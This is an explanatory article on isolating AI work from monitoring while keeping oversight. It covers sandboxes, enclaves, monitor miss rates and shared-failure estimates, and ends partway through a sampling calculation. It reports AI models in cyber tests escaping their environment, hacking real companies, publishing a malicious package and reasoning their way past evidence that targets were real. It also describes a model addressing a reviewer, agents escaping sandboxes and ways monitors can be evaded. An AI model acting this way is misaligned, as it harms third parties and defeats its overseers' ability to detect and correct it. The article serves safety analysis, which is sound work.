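# Surveillance-free computing zones: isolating work from monitoring while keeping AI systems under oversight

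## What a surveillance-free zone is in computing

In computing, a surveillance-free zone is a part of a computer system that a specified monitor cannot see into. The phrase is not an established technical term, and engineers use narrower names for the arrangements it covers. These include sealed virtual machines, encrypted enclaves, test ranges where the usual safeguards are off, and services that keep no record of use. A bank may want such a zone so that an AI model can work on its customers' files without the cloud company being able to read them. A laboratory that measures how well a model can hack needs one because it has to switch off the filters that would otherwise stop the test.

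Calling a computer "private" or "unmonitored" means little without saying who is unable to monitor it, because hardly any computer is hidden from everybody. Suppose a hospital rents a machine from a cloud company and runs an AI system on patient records in the machine's encrypted memory. The machine is a surveillance-free zone with respect to the cloud company, which cannot read the records, but not with respect to the hospital's own security staff, who can read everything on it.

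Monitoring here means observing a system's actions, data or reasoning, whether by software or people, live or afterwards. Oversight is the broader ability of responsible people to learn what a system is doing and to correct or stop it. Monitoring is one way to achieve oversight but doesn't guarantee it, since a person may watch a system without having the power to stop it. A zone's boundary is the line between the zone and everything else, including every permitted path across it.

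A computing environment is a surveillance-free zone if the monitor can't see into it, even if nobody planned it or calls it one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs classifiers (programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds) to block help with building biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The conversations were therefore a zone with respect to these classifiers for eleven months.

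### Reach, view and record

All of these arrangements are usually called "isolated", but the word covers three properties that a designer has to treat separately: what the program inside can access (reach), who can see inside (view), and what remains afterwards for someone to examine (record). Containment, in the strict sense, limits only reach.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program runs with restricted access to files, networks and other systems. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects definitions from several government documents. In one, an untrusted application gets only essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. In another, potentially malicious software can use only the system resources it is authorised to use. The definitions all cover what a program can access, but none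 covers who may monitor it. In practice the owner of the host machine can usually monitor everything in the sandbox, which is why researchers use sandboxes to study computer viruses.

An air gap limits reach more thoroughly. The glossary of the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical connection. Data cross only when a person moves them, such as on a disk. As a side effect, the gap also limits view, because a monitoring service that works over the network can no longer observe the machines, although staff in the room can see as much as before.

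A trusted execution environment limits who can view the work, because it is a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how an encryption engine scrambles data before they enter memory and unscrambles them only when a computation needs them, so the protection holds even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. Google's *Technology dependencies*, part of the documentation for a system built on such hardware, lists the parties that the hardware keeps out: the host operating system, the administrators of the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) and the cloud provider. These protections do not limit what the program can reach, and a program in encrypted memory can have an open internet connection. Even when the data are secret, an outsider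 can learn something about the program through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code is running.

Zero data retention is an arrangement in which an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. It is mainly for organisations rather than individuals; Anthropic, for example, retains what people type into its consumer plans. The provider's computers still have to process the text to answer, and safety software can scan it while they do.

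| Arrangement | Reach: what can the program inside get at? | View: who can see inside? | Record: what remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | Only the files, network and other resources that its rules allow | Usually the owner of the host machine, in full | Whatever the owner chooses to log |
| Air-gapped network | Nothing outside, unless a person carries data across | People and software on site; no remote monitor | Local logs, if the site keeps them |
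| Trusted execution environment | No limit from the memory protection itself; network rules decide | The program inside, but not the machine's operator | Whatever the program inside writes out |
| Service with zero data retention | No change; the tools connected to the model decide | The provider's software, while it handles the request | No stored prompts or outputs at the provider; the customer may keep copies |

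A designer can change one column without changing the others. Running a sandbox inside a trusted execution environment removes the operator's view but keeps the limits on the program. Deleting a sandbox's logs every night changes the record but not reach or view. Two products that AI companies announced in 2026 deliberately separate view from record. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is meant to monitor for safety without retaining prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme that keeps a record, but in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. A description of a zone therefore needs to specify who holds the record as well as who has the view.

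The independence is limited because a log can contain only what some software could access at the time. A zone that shuts out every monitor therefore leaves no useful record.

Treating isolation as a single property has had practical consequences. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, as the test required. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), another organisation operated the test environment, which had an internet connection because of a misconfiguration, although the model's instructions said it had none. The models therefore had a wider reach than the people in charge believed. Anthropic's view of the models' activity was also limited. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally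 it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Monitoring could have caught the open connection if it had been designed to do so.

### What a monitor of an AI system can observe

A monitor can observe little about a program that adds up invoices besides its inputs and results. It can observe much more about an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by itself and acts using software tools. A zone may close some of these channels of observation and leave others open.

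Network traffic is the outermost channel. A monitor at the boundary can record which addresses the system contacts, when, and how much data passes, even where encryption hides the content. It needs no access to the inside, so this channel often remains available when the others are not. Tool calls are the model's requests to do something, such as run a command, open a file or send a message. Most harm that an agent could do outside its conversation requires them. Outputs are the text, code and files that the model delivers at the end.

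OpenAI considers it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review by hand more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer. The company therefore turned to the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. This reasoning is in ordinary language, so a person or a second model can read it, and OpenAI found that leading reasoning models commonly state their intent there very clearly. A monitor with access to it may detect that a model intends to cheat on a task even when the finished code shows no sign of it.

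How long this will stay true is uncertain. Anthropic tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, because it is concerned that this teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning, but it has disclosed that a fraction of its training runs did so by accident. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, argues that newer models are harder to monitor and that OpenAI seems to play down the loss. The essay quotes the model's system card, the safety document released with it, in which OpenAI treats the model's own alignment as the main protection against harm in large-scale external use and values misalignment monitoring mainly for showing misbehaviour. On that account, a developer that cannot see into a zone mainly loses knowledge of how its model misbehaves there.

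The deepest level of monitoring uses internal activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its next word. A person cannot read them directly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes a way to use them when an agent is deciding whether to use a tool. The method breaks the activations down into simpler features. From these, one small detector, or probe, estimates whether the task needs a tool, and another estimates how risky the next tool action is likely to be. The surrounding software then allows the action, sends it for review or blocks it. Comparing the probe's signal with what the task required and what the agent did distinguishes missed tool calls from needless ones. In the standard design that the paper uses for contrast, such errors are found only after the action, in logs or output checks. The method requires access to the model's activations while it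 runs, so a developer whose model runs in a customer's sealed hardware cannot use it unless the probes run there too.

When monitoring happens matters as much as the channel it covers. Live monitoring can stop an action before or during it, whereas retrospective review examines stored records after the work is done. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which had led to a compromise of outside systems. Retrospective review cannot undo an action, but it can find faults that nobody thought to look for at the time.

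Live monitoring requires access to the work as it happens, while retrospective review requires a record of it. Zero data retention can therefore prevent the provider from reviewing the work later while still allowing live monitoring.

The separation is less clear for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model whose steps could each look acceptable while together leading to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that reads the entire run as it develops and can pause the session and call in the user. Such a monitor needs access to the earlier steps, and a run may last days or weeks, so even live monitoring requires some record for as long as the task continues. OpenAI also needed records of the model's earlier failures to test the new safeguards, which it did by replaying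 a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, though this is the developer's own assessment on a small sample.

### Whom a zone shuts out

A zone may have good reasons to exclude someone who would have noticed a failure. People outside the zone cannot tell whether all is well or something has quietly gone wrong.

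*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving network defenders privileged access to powerful AI, notes that some of the information that would help a developer spot unauthorised use is information the defenders would consider too sensitive to share outside their organisation. It adds that competing developers have an incentive to offer access with less monitoring or data retention, because customers may prefer it. Demand for surveillance-free zones can therefore grow without anyone having judged them safe.

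A customer may want a surveillance-free zone for reasons other than hiding misconduct. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* points out that the systems AI laboratories use to scan conversations for harm could also be used for surveillance, and that the people being monitored have no technical way to check whether the monitoring stays within its stated scope.

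The drawbacks of a zone depend on which party it excludes. Encrypted memory usually excludes the machine's operator, because a dishonest employee or an intruder with the operator's privileges could otherwise copy the data. But the operator is also well placed to notice when a rented machine starts attacking neighbouring machines, and an operator who can't read the memory must rely mainly on network traffic.

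Excluding the AI's developer protects a customer's secrets from a company that may serve the customer's competitors. It also removes the party that knows most about how the model misbehaves and that could recognise misuse spread thinly across many accounts. Developers can fail to monitor activity inside their own companies, too. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

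Outside auditors may have to be kept out of a zone because the program inside is a trade secret. Google's *System overview*, on the Encrypted Zone framework, describes a partial substitute in which auditors examine the open-source code that enforces the privacy rules and the declarations of what each program may do, but never see the closed program. They can establish this way that data do not leave by a forbidden path, but they cannot learn from the enforcement code whether the program does something harmful within its permitted paths.

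The state may also want to know who is training or running a powerful model. Lu's *Compute Monitoring* argues that compelling cloud companies to give the government access to users' data may be an unconstitutional search under US law, particularly where users have protected the data with encryption and confidential computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, is sympathetic to regulation but shares part of this worry. Its paper *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* counts the erosion of personal privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst ways governance could fail, though it suggests that it may be possible to have both verification and privacy. MIRI hopes to achieve this with hardware that records which software runs and gives users information they can verify without trusting the machine's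 operator.

The AI is normally the one being observed, but it can also be an observer. A model that has read how its monitors work, in its training data or in files it can access, may be able to behave well only where it is monitored. During the training of one Claude model, Anthropic noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. When the company later put its escape-detecting classifier into training environments, it modified the design so that training would not reward the model for evading the classifier. Overseers who keep such details from the AI create a surveillance-free zone in which the AI is the monitor being kept out. They lose some of its help by doing so, because developers already use AI models to review more transcripts and training environments than people could read, and a model cannot find mistakes in an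 oversight plan it is not allowed to see.

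## Deciding whether work needs to be isolated from monitoring

Security agencies expect organisations to monitor their AI agents. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), six agencies from five countries advise organisations to maintain ongoing visibility of what their agents do. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour, logs and a way to halt an agent. Anyone who wants a surveillance-free zone is therefore asking for an exception, and should be able to answer four questions:

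1. Which monitor would the zone shut out, and what harm does that monitor do by observing the work?
2. Would a narrower exemption avoid the harm?
3. How many more serious failures would go unnoticed inside the zone?
4. Does the harm from monitoring outweigh the harm from those failures?

### The harm that monitoring does

A useful answer to the first question names one monitor and something specific that goes wrong because it is there.

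The most common problem is that a monitor that keeps records makes a second copy of what it observes, and more people may be able to search the logs than could open the original file. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can send records of its activity to a customer's security team through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting such records. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* warns that if administrators choose to export the details of tool calls, the records may include file paths, command arguments and other sensitive values. Even without those details, an error message can repeat part of the request that caused it.

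Monitoring can also interfere with a test, as when a filter blocks the cyberattack that a laboratory is trying to measure. A monitor that only records does not interfere unless the model detects it and behaves differently. A laboratory therefore has good reason to switch off blocking during a test, but it can usually leave recording on.

A legal duty may forbid the monitoring. A law firm might breach its duty to a client by copying the client's documents to an outside monitoring service, even if nobody there opened them. But legal duties can also require monitoring, and some companies can comply only if their security software can inspect every machine. A designer needs to find out what the rule prohibits, because a rule against disclosure to outsiders is no reason to exclude the firm's own security staff.

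The least obvious harm is that monitoring can give the monitored system a way to influence its monitor. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, itself a language model, decides whether risky actions may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results its tools return. Anthropic was concerned that the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action. When Anthropic tried including the prose and tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Investigators can also open such a channel by accident. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that staff once discussed a working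 attack prompt in a Slack thread that some internal agents could read.

If the person proposing a zone can't identify any harm of this kind, the work should stay under monitoring.

### Narrower exemptions

Usually only part of the monitoring causes the harm, and a designer can remove that part while keeping the rest.

Redaction removes sensitive content from the record. Current versions of Cowork's desktop application export only metadata by default, such as which tool ran, whether it succeeded and how long it took. This may solve most of the problem for a company worried about secrets in its logs. But according to Anthropic's documentation for the export, the metadata includes the paths of the folders a user connects, whatever the setting, so a folder named after a planned merger could reveal the merger. The customer can filter such names out when the data arrives. Redaction also makes monitoring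 less informative, because a security team with only metadata can see that the agent ran a command but not what the command did.

Anthropic accepted a similar drawback when it hid tool results from its classifier. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a job the agent looked up from one it invented.

Another option is to let fewer people read the record. Two named security officers might have access, or software might scan everything and show a person only the passages it flags. This works for a legal duty that bars particular people from seeing the data, but not for one that forbids copying the data into the record.

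Delayed access suits tests, because a reader who sees nothing until the test is over cannot interfere with it. An organisation can also keep transcripts of ordinary work and open them only when it has a reason to investigate. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes an interface that lets a customer's compliance staff retrieve session transcripts from both products. However, delayed review cannot stop an action, and it can miss harmful actions that look normal in the record. In Anthropic's example, a malicious document steers an agent into sending data out, and the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

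The organisation must also decide on delayed access before work begins. In its training material, Anthropic advises customers to switch on recording before giving staff access to Claude, because nobody can fill a gap in the record later.

The designer can also monitor only the zone's boundary. Cowork now runs by default in temporary sandboxes on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, all traffic leaving a sandbox goes through a proxy that allows only approved destinations and that the sandbox cannot bypass or reconfigure.

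However, a list of approved destinations gives less protection than it seems to. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that an earlier version of Cowork could send a user's files to an attacker. The boundary check allowed the transfer because the destination was Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to contact to work, but the files were going to someone else's account on that service. Anthropic changed the check so that it also verifies that each request carries the current session's credentials. A boundary monitor therefore has to check on whose behalf data are being sent as well as where they are going, which may mean inspecting more of the traffic.

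### Containment and supervision at Anthropic

Customers can still need monitoring when an AI system is well contained. Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains Claude gives strong reasons for relying on containment, but it also describes a case in which containment removed monitoring that customers needed.

Claude Code originally asked the user's permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic interprets this as approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request the more requests they see. The approval rate alone isn't proof of fatigue, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

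Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, provides better evidence. The approval rate had reached 97% by then. Anthropic had also commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

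The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic was also testing a feature of its own product. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue. According to the same article, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently do pay attention when the question is about the direction of the work and comes up less often.

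A sandbox reduces the number of permission requests because most actions inside it can't damage anything outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut these requests by 84% in internal use. The sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secrets it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

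Containment is also useful because a monitor may have nothing suspicious to detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included stealing credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, safeguards that compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes had no discrepancy to detect. A boundary that kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the outgoing transfer would have stopped the theft regardless of who gave the instructions.

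Anthropic applied this reasoning more strictly to Cowork. Most Cowork users are not programmers and can't judge whether a command is safe, so asking them to approve commands would achieve little. The first version ran the whole agent on the user's computer in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent could reach the folder the user selected and almost nothing else on the computer. The user's passwords and keys stayed outside the virtual machine.

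Anthropic ran its agent in a virtual machine to limit the agent's reach. This also hid the agent's work from customers' security teams, creating a surveillance-free zone. Their endpoint detection software, which looks for signs of intrusion on an organisation's laptops and servers, could tell that the virtual machine was running but couldn't inspect what happened inside it. Security teams asked why when their companies evaluated the product.

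In May Anthropic offered those customers event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, and acknowledged that this was not the same as live monitoring. In June, Cowork activity still did not appear in customers' audit logs or in the interface for compliance staff, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. Compliance staff can now retrieve transcripts, and Anthropic describes the event export as a real-time stream. But endpoint software still can't inspect the virtual machine, and it can't observe the newer cloud sessions at all because they run on Anthropic's computers.

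A real-time stream is still a weaker safeguard than endpoint software. Cowork produces the events in the stream, so a fault in Cowork could affect both the agent's behaviour and the record of it. Endpoint software monitors the computer independently of Cowork.

Excluding endpoint software was hard to justify under the four questions, because Anthropic's account identifies no harm that the software would have done by observing Cowork. The exclusion was a side effect of a sensible decision about containment. Anthropic later moved the component that directs the agent's work out of the virtual machine, because a failed start of the virtual machine had made all of Cowork unusable. It also moved out the local connectors that link Cowork to other software, partly because they were harder to audit inside. The code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine. A sensor installed there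 could restore live monitoring, but an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to switch the sensor off.

### Estimating what oversight loses

A simple formula helps to estimate how much oversight a zone gives up. Let *p* be the probability that the boundary fails during a task, so that the agent reaches something it shouldn't. Let *m* be the probability that a working monitor misses such a failure. Sometimes the cause of a boundary failure also blinds the monitor, as when one configuration error opens the network and stops the logs. Let *c* be the fraction of boundary failures in which this happens. Then

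probability of an undetected failure = *p*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*].

The monitor cannot detect anything in a fraction *c* of boundary failures. It works normally in the remaining 1 − *c* and misses a fraction *m* of those.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.01 and *m* is 0.1. If the boundary and the monitor never share a cause of failure, the probability of an undetected failure is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. If they share a cause in 30% of boundary failures, it is 0.01 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 0.0037. With no monitor, every boundary failure goes undetected and the probability is 0.01. Over 10,000 tasks, these figures correspond to 10, 37 and 100 undetected failures.

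Anthropic has published miss rates that can be used as other values of *m*. The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier evaluation, the auto mode classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. None of these rates was measured on boundary failures, so the table is only a rough guide.

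| Monitor | *m* | Undetected failures per 10,000 tasks if *c* = 0 | If *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Person approving each request | 0.864 | 86 | 90 |
| Classifier, at its rate for real overstepping | 0.17 | 17 | 42 |
| Monitor assumed in the example | 0.1 | 10 | 37 |
| Classifier, at its rate for artificial data theft | 0.057 | 6 | 34 |

*Illustrative figures, with p = 0.01 throughout.*

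A tired person approving every request is hardly better than no monitor. The table also shows that a shared cause limits the benefit of a better monitor. When *c* is 0, reducing the miss rate from 17% to 5.7% cuts undetected failures by about two thirds. When *c* is 0.3, the same improvement cuts them by only about a fifth, because even a perfect monitor would leave 30 failures undetected.

Removing the existing monitor to create a zone raises the rate of undetected failures by *p*(1 − *c*)(1 − *m*). In the example with *c* at 0.3, this adds 63 undetected failures per 10,000 tasks. Suppose that a narrower exemption, redacting the logs, would be enough to protect the secrets but would make the monitor miss 40% of failures instead of 10%. There would then be 58 undetected failures instead of 37, an increase of 21, which is a third of the increase from the zone.

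To compare this loss with the harm from monitoring, the designer must also estimate how much damage detection would prevent. If each detected failure lets staff prevent $50,000 of damage on average, the zone costs about $3.2 million over 10,000 tasks and redaction about $1.1 million. The zone makes sense only if the extra harm it avoids, compared with redaction, is worth more than the $2.1 million difference. If only retrospective monitoring is available, the $50,000 figure should be lower because some of the damage will already have happened. If the law prohibits the monitoring outright, this calculation cannot justify it, and the organisation must find a lawful form of monitoring, accept the zone, or not do the work.

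The formula assumes that the boundary is equally likely to fail with or without monitoring. This assumption is optimistic if the agent can tell when it is unmonitored and behaves worse then.

### Why shared failure is hard to measure

An organisation can estimate *p* by attacking its own boundary and *m* by giving its monitor examples of bad behaviour. These experiments are straightforward, though both estimates may be poor. *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac, had full access to all files* (Lovejoy, 2026) reports that security researchers demonstrated in July that Cowork could get out of the sandbox meant to control its access to a Mac. This shows that *p* is not zero for a boundary in commercial use.

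Estimating *c* is harder because the cases that matter most are those nobody noticed. If an organisation's monitor was working during every known boundary failure, there may be no shared causes of failure, or the organisation may never have learned of the failures in which the monitor was blind. It can't rely on outside victims to report them. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three companies that Claude models breached in the tests Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 had not noticed.

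Even with a complete list, an organisation has usually had too few boundary failures to estimate *c* precisely. If it has had ten and the monitor worked in all of them, *c* could still be as high as about 0.26 at 95% confidence. Showing that *c* is below 0.03 would take around 100 boundary failures with the monitor working in every one, and an organisation with a good boundary may never see that many. It can break the boundary on purpose and check whether the monitor keeps working, but that only tests the causes it has thought of.

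Assuming that *c* is zero can make a set of weak safeguards look extremely strong, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows. One safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a chance of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. But if a single cause could disable all ten and arose once in a thousand tasks, the chance of disaster would be about one in a thousand.

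In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands. Human testers refused 13.6% of commands overall, so they would have refused about 16 of those 116 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's. They refused six. The sample is small, but it suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous. If so, a company that added human approval as a second check would catch fewer of the missed commands than the testers' overall refusal rate implies.

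AI monitors may share even more blind spots with the agents they monitor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, defend and test software, describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents based on 23 models produced 48 programs from the same specification. Many of the programs failed in the same way. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. This concern applies to Claude Code's auto mode classifier, which was a Claude model when Anthropic described its design. Hiding the agent's prose from the classifier prevents the agent from persuading it, but doesn't change the classifier's blind spots.

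A designer who can't measure *c* can still inspect the system to see where it is likely to be high. By default, Cowork's event exporter for sessions on a user's computer runs on that computer and sends events over its network connection, so a fault in the computer could affect both the work and the reporting. The proxy for Cowork's cloud sessions is outside the sandbox, so a compromised sandbox doesn't automatically compromise the proxy. But moving a monitor outside can limit the information it has. Anthropic put its improved check for local sessions inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish a request made by Cowork from any other request. This gave the monitor information it needed to reduce *m*, but put it in the same environment as the code it was checking.

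### How more capable agents change the estimate

More capable agents affect *p* in two opposing ways. They are less likely to misunderstand a situation and cross a boundary by mistake, but they are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete an assigned task. A company that upgrades its model may therefore have fewer boundary failures for a while, with a larger share coming from routes its tests don't cover.

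The effect on *m* is also mixed. Capable agents write longer and more ambitious commands, which makes it harder for a person to notice when the work has gone off course. Several agents working together are even harder to follow. But automated monitors improve too. After Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems, attacked the auto mode classifier and shared some of its successful attacks, Anthropic reduced the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement was on attacks Apollo hadn't shared, so Anthropic had done more than patch the examples it was shown.

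An agent that wanted to avoid detection could also deliberately wait until the monitor was down before testing the boundary. Boundary failures and monitor failures would then coincide far more often than by chance, and this pattern could not be detected from records of past accidents. Anthropic reports that it does not currently see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice, though it checks every model for this before release. If an agent might do so, it is cautious to assume that *c* is close to 1 whenever the agent can tell that the monitor isn't working.

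Current priorities in AI security could make the problem worse if organisations pursue them separately. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services. Participants ranked confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep the machine's operator out, fourth in importance. They gave fifth place in cost-effectiveness to research into AI systems that attack their host computers. Before using confidential computing, an organisation that worries about such attacks should work out how it would detect one.

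Finally, the damage from each failure may grow even if failures become rarer. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it says it would have rejected outright a year earlier. In the example with *c* at 0.3, a tenfold increase in damage per undetected failure would cancel out a reduction in *p* from 0.01 to 0.001. An organisation that approved a zone for one model should therefore repeat the estimate when it installs a more capable model or gives the existing one more access.

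## Running dangerous AI tests in isolated environments

If a developer leaves its filters on while testing whether a new model can break into computers, the model may score low only because the filters blocked it. The developer then learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the filters, and can't judge which safeguards the model needs before release.

The usual test is a capture-the-flag challenge. The model gets a made-up scenario and a simulated network, and has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The classifiers that Anthropic ships with its released models would block this test, since firing once is enough to end a session. When Anthropic ran three versions of them over transcripts of such tests, all three fired within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise.

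Testers therefore switch the classifiers off but keep some other protections. In Anthropic's tests, the Claude models still had their safety training, and the company kept transcripts. Such a test range is a surveillance-free zone only in that it has no misuse monitors, and it leaves a record that people can review later.

Isolation is supposed to make dangerous tests safe by limiting the model's reach. An attack on a made-up company inside a sealed network harms nobody. But without a live monitor, nobody will notice if the seal fails until someone reads the transcripts. Hacking tests also strain the boundary more than office work does because, as Anthropic points out, they favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times.

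### The incidents in Anthropic's tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began checking whether Claude had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, or individual test attempts, in which Claude could have reached the internet. By July 24, the company had found six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

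An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the environments had internet access even though the prompts told Claude they did not, and neither company knew this until the July review. Irregular told Axios (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026) that it was still investigating, so most of the detail about what went wrong comes from Anthropic.

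In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name was almost the same as the simulated target's. When the model couldn't find the flag on the simulated target, it searched more widely, found the company's website and took user records and credentials. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic offers only to selected partners, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these systems leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.

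In the remaining run, the test software shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours, partway through the run. The model searched for the target, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

A live monitor would have had time to act in all of these runs, but much less in some than in others. According to Anthropic, each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th. If the actions were evenly spaced, a monitor would have had at least seven hours to step in between the two. Opus 4.7 worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions, then found the real company and began downloading email addresses about 25 actions later. On the same assumption, a monitor would have had between 7 and 25 minutes.

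### How Anthropic changed its reading

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that a model told it had no internet access could reasonably mistake real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming two faults in the models as well as its own security. In September it withdrew much of its initial interpretation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

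The evidence for biased reasoning is fairly good. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the incident run's actions, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the run itself, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in its reasoning only about 1% of the time.

Researchers also replayed the run from chosen points after editing what the model had seen. At one decision point, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead hardly changed. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet kept the model off its original route. On replay, the research model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which makes its restraint look less reassuring.

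These numbers warrant caution. AI models did much of the grading, and a replay begins after the model has already gone off course, which may itself encourage it to continue. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what the results meant.

The operational cause stands under the new reading, and Anthropic still believes that a properly sealed environment would have prevented every incident. But designers now have less reason to assume that a good model will notice and stop when a seal fails, which the July account had left room to hope.

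The September assessment also added a fourth incident, which brought the total number of runs involved to seven. While assembling transcripts for an outside review in August, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. In one, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the abort command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

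Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

### What a sample of transcripts can find

Before July, Anthropic generally checked its tests only by sampling transcripts afterwards. Its public accounts give no sampling rate.

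Suppose that reviewers read a random share *s* of the transcripts. They miss any particular bad run with probability 1 − *s*. If the selections are independent, they miss all six runs found in July with probability (1 − *s*)^6. Therefore

probability of reading at least one of the six = 1 − (1 − *s*)^6.

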